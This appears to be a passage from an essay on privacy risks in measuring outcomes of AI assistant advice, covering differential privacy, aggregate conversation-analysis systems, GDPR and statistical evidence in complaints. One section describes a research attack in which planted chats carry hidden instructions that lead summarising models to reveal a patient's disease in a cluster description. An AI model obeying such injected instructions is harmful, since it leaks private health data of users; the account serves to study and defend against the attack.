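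Publishing only summaries is safer, but they can leak too. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like* (2011), attacked collaborative filtering through the lists of related items that shops and other websites show to everyone. Suppose an attacker knows six obscure books that someone owns. If the same new title climbs the related-items lists of all six at once, that person has probably just added it. The researchers could make the method more cautious or less:

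- On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, it made 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six with 90% accuracy.
- On Hunch, a recommendation site, it worked out a third of test users' secret answers without error.
- In a simulation using the Netflix data, it inferred 4.5% of active users' ratings with 90% accuracy.

It worked best on people with unusual tastes.

Averages of health data can leak in a similar way. Suppose a company reports that 20 night-shift nurses in one town sleep 6.00 hours on average. After one more nurse joins the study, the average for all 21 is 5.95. Anyone who knows who joined can work out how long she sleeps:

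(21 × 5.95) − (20 × 6.00) ≈ 5 hours

### The cost of protecting small groups

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to results before anyone publishes them. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to conversations with AI. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the nurse's record as without it. The published average may still show that night-shift nurses sleep badly, but it would show much the same without her record.

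For the mean of n values between 0 and 1, one person can change the result by at most 1/n. The analyst therefore adds noise with a scale of

1/(nε)

With ε = 0.5, this is 0.1 for 20 users and 0.001 for 2,000. If the mean is the share of users who recovered, the noise averages 10 percentage points in the smaller group and 0.1 percentage points in the larger.

For hours of sleep, which might range from 0 to 12, the noise is 12 times as large. An estimate of benefit also subtracts one noisy average from another. With ε = 0.5 and a standard deviation of one hour between users, the typical errors are:

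| People in each group | Error from chance (hours) | Error from privacy noise (hours) | Total error (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Matching people more closely leaves a smaller group, which increases the noise. Estimates for small groups are already uncertain, and the noise makes them much more so, because it grows faster than chance error as a group shrinks. For the 50 people most like the woman with the new job, the noise would be about three times the 0.3-hour benefit the analyst is looking for.

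Each further result also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up. If the company publishes sleep, mood and employment after two months and again after a year, it has to make the noise in each of the six results six times as large to keep the total ε at 0.5.

The noise protects users from people who see the results, but not from the company or from someone who steals its data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the risks of collecting so much data in one place.

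### Systems that study conversations in aggregate

AI companies already have ways to study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model describes each remaining group.
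4. Another model removes descriptions that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the system on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. But they say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such detailed text, so users' privacy depends partly on how well the models follow instructions.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to exploit this. The attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker sends the assistant 49 chats that mention these facts, so that the system groups them with the patient's chat and the group reaches a minimum size of 50. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the models to reveal the disease in the group's description.

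The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented patients among 1,000 other chats. When the attacker named a disease only if it appeared in a matching description, the answer was almost always right. The attacker could name a disease for 65% of patients when the system ran on one family of open models, and for 17% when it ran on Claude models. With 100,000 chats, the attacker could do so for only 2% of patients when the system ran on Claude models, despite now knowing five symptoms.

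Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) notes that the company samples conversations at random and publishes the sampling dates only afterwards. If a study sampled one conversation in 100, an attacker would need to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's own chat would probably not be included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations. The risk seems small for a study that takes one random sample, but it would be greater for an outcome study that followed the same people for months, especially if an attacker knew who was taking part.

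Google's Urania offers a formal privacy guarantee. It describes each group of conversations using only keywords from a fixed list, and it adds noise to the keyword counts before selecting them. This protection reduces detail. When Liu and colleagues cut the main ε values to a fifth, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The share of topics that the system captured, compared with a version without formal privacy, fell from 72% to 8%. Even then, the ε values added up to at least 4, a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 0.5.

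*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania, with a total ε of at most 0.04, to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It dropped groups of fewer than 50. The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people with many conversations. For someone with 50 in the pool, the limit on how much the results could depend on that person loosens from a factor of 1.04 to one of 7.4 (e^(50 × 0.04)). An outcome study would need a guarantee that covers everything it holds about a person.

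None of this work measures outcomes. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report what people ask for, such as changes to the lighting, but not what they do with the images. According to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer system with formal guarantees, earlier research mostly counts each attribute of the data separately. An analyst studying outcomes needs to combine attributes, for example to see how shift workers slept after one kind of advice.

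OpenAI has linked conversations to outside data. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations. HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* explains that a separate company held employment data on users and that researchers could run only approved queries. This arrangement, called a data clean room, returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The study could therefore report that 52% of managers' work messages were about writing, but not whether ChatGPT had helped their careers. Researchers could begin to study that if the clean room also held later job records.

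Anthropic has come closer to measuring benefit. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only aggregate results. One team, from METR, compared Claude's guesses of how long programming tasks would have taken without AI to the time the tasks actually took. Those guesses correlated with real completion times from an earlier study, but they are still a grading model's judgments of transcripts. Anthropic also found that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

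Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified no one, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that studies like the pilot protect users' identities, but an outcome study would be different. Anthropic says it would revisit its risk analysis if it ever "supported longitudinal research", meaning research that follows people over time. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic also tells users that Clio never analyses any specific person's behaviour.

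Anthropic's interview studies come closest to linking AI help with later results. On a privacy page for participants, the company says it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and compare their answers across several interviews. Those answers could include how people are sleeping or whether they still have their jobs.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies. For a company that surveys its users about sleep, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which users can later withdraw. Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law. The company must also have a legal ground that GDPR requires for using any personal data, collect no more than it needs, and assess the risks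 beforehand if it handles health data on a large scale. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts gets the same protection. A list of the topics someone asked an assistant about could therefore count as health data.

The GDPR still applies when names are replaced with codes, because the company has to be able to match each chat with the same person's later answers. Using old chats for an outcome study may also be a new purpose, which the company would have to justify. The law makes this easier for scientific research, but a company's routine product testing may not count as scientific research.

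The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous results. Anthropic's appendix summarises three tests for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The data must not single anyone out, be matchable with other information about the same person, or support specific conclusions about an individual. An average over 800 people could pass these tests, but the records behind it could not, because the analyst needs them to connect each person's advice with that person's sleep.

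These rules favour a trial with volunteers over tracking every user. A company could ask 1,600 people for consent and learn whether its sleep advice works for people like them. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone.

### Answering one person's complaint

Suppose the woman with the new job complains that she has slept worse since following the advice, and the company replies that people like her usually benefit. That may be false even if the average benefit is 0.3 hours. If individual benefits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 hours, 27% of users would sleep less because of the advice. The company can't check this directly, because nobody can observe each person's benefit.

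Even if most people benefit, the reply may not be a fair answer to her. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who crashes at night while avoiding a swerving taxi. She doesn't know whose taxi it was, but six in ten taxis in town that night belonged to a company called Red Cab. Red Cab is probably responsible, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay on this evidence alone. Thomson argued that the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the accident. If a witness had seen a red taxi, the taxi itself would have caused the witness's report.

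David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed a related idea in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. They argued that courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If a court relied on a company's share of the taxis, driving carefully would not help the company win the case.

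The average for similar users is not sensitive in this way, because it would be almost the same whether the advice helped this woman or harmed her. For the same reason, it gives the company little incentive to take care over a single chat. The transcript can show whether the assistant made a mistake, such as ignoring steroid tablets she had mentioned. But it doesn't record whether she later slept well, so the company also has to ask her what happened.

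An overseer who relies on outcomes can reply that every judgment about an individual draws on other cases. Frederick Schauer made this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We believe a witness partly because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and a sleep doctor who blames the steroids relies on how they affected other patients. In "We Are All Different" (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen concluded that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, statistical or not.

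This seems the best standard for handling complaints. The company treats the woman unfairly if it cites the average without reading her chat. But it should also consider how often similar people get worse without the advice. Suppose 10% of users who got the advice sleep worse two months later, compared with 8% of similar users who didn't. If the advice protected nobody from getting worse, it caused

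(10 − 8) / 10 = 20%

of the cases among those who got it. A company that relied on this figure alone would reject every complaint, because each is probably mistaken, although one in five is right. By reading the chats and talking to the users, it may be able to tell some of them apart.

By contrast, a company deciding what its assistant should tell people who start new jobs doesn't yet know who will do badly, and any policy may leave some of them worse off than another would have. The average benefit is therefore a reasonable basis for that decision. The company could keep the advice because it helps on average and still uphold the woman's complaint, apologise to her, and have the assistant ask about medication in future.

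### Users with few others like them

Averages are least useful to people with unusual needs. Suppose an assistant tells users with sleep problems to avoid daytime naps, and most of them sleep 0.3 hours more as a result. People with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness, sleep 0.5 hours less because they need their naps. If the company can compare only 12 people with narcolepsy who got the advice with 12 who didn't, its estimate of the effect has a standard error of 0.41 hours and could easily miss the harm.

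Partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for everyone, could hide the harm completely. If true benefits vary between groups by 0.1 hours, as in the earlier example, the narcolepsy group's own result gets a weight of only 0.06. Even if the company happened to measure the loss exactly, the pooled estimate would be

0.06 × (−0.5) + 0.94 × 0.3 ≈ 0.25 hours

The company would conclude that the advice helps people with narcolepsy almost as much as it helps everyone else.

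Privacy safeguards can also hide these users. A minimum group size of 50 or 100 would remove them from the results, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. With ε = 0.5, the privacy noise in their estimated benefit would be about four hours. Urania's tests suggest that rarer kinds of conversation may be affected most. The first tightening of privacy cut the number of groups by 11% but the share of topics captured by 36%. However, Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics were lost.

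To check how a minority fares, a company also has to record who belongs to that minority. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, examine the risks of collecting such data and dispute the idea that clever methods and enough data can overcome discrimination. Members of small groups are often the easiest to identify. Under Anthropic's appendix, learning a sensitive fact about a small, recognisable group counts as a privacy harm, even without singling out one member.

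A specialist could find the problem for people with narcolepsy without any outcome data, because doctors often recommend planned naps for the condition. A company could have specialists test the assistant with invented users who have uncommon conditions, without exposing anyone's records. It could also invite people with narcolepsy to report how the advice worked for them. If even one complains about the advice on naps, the company should have a specialist check it immediately, because there may never be enough similar users for the harm to show up in an average.
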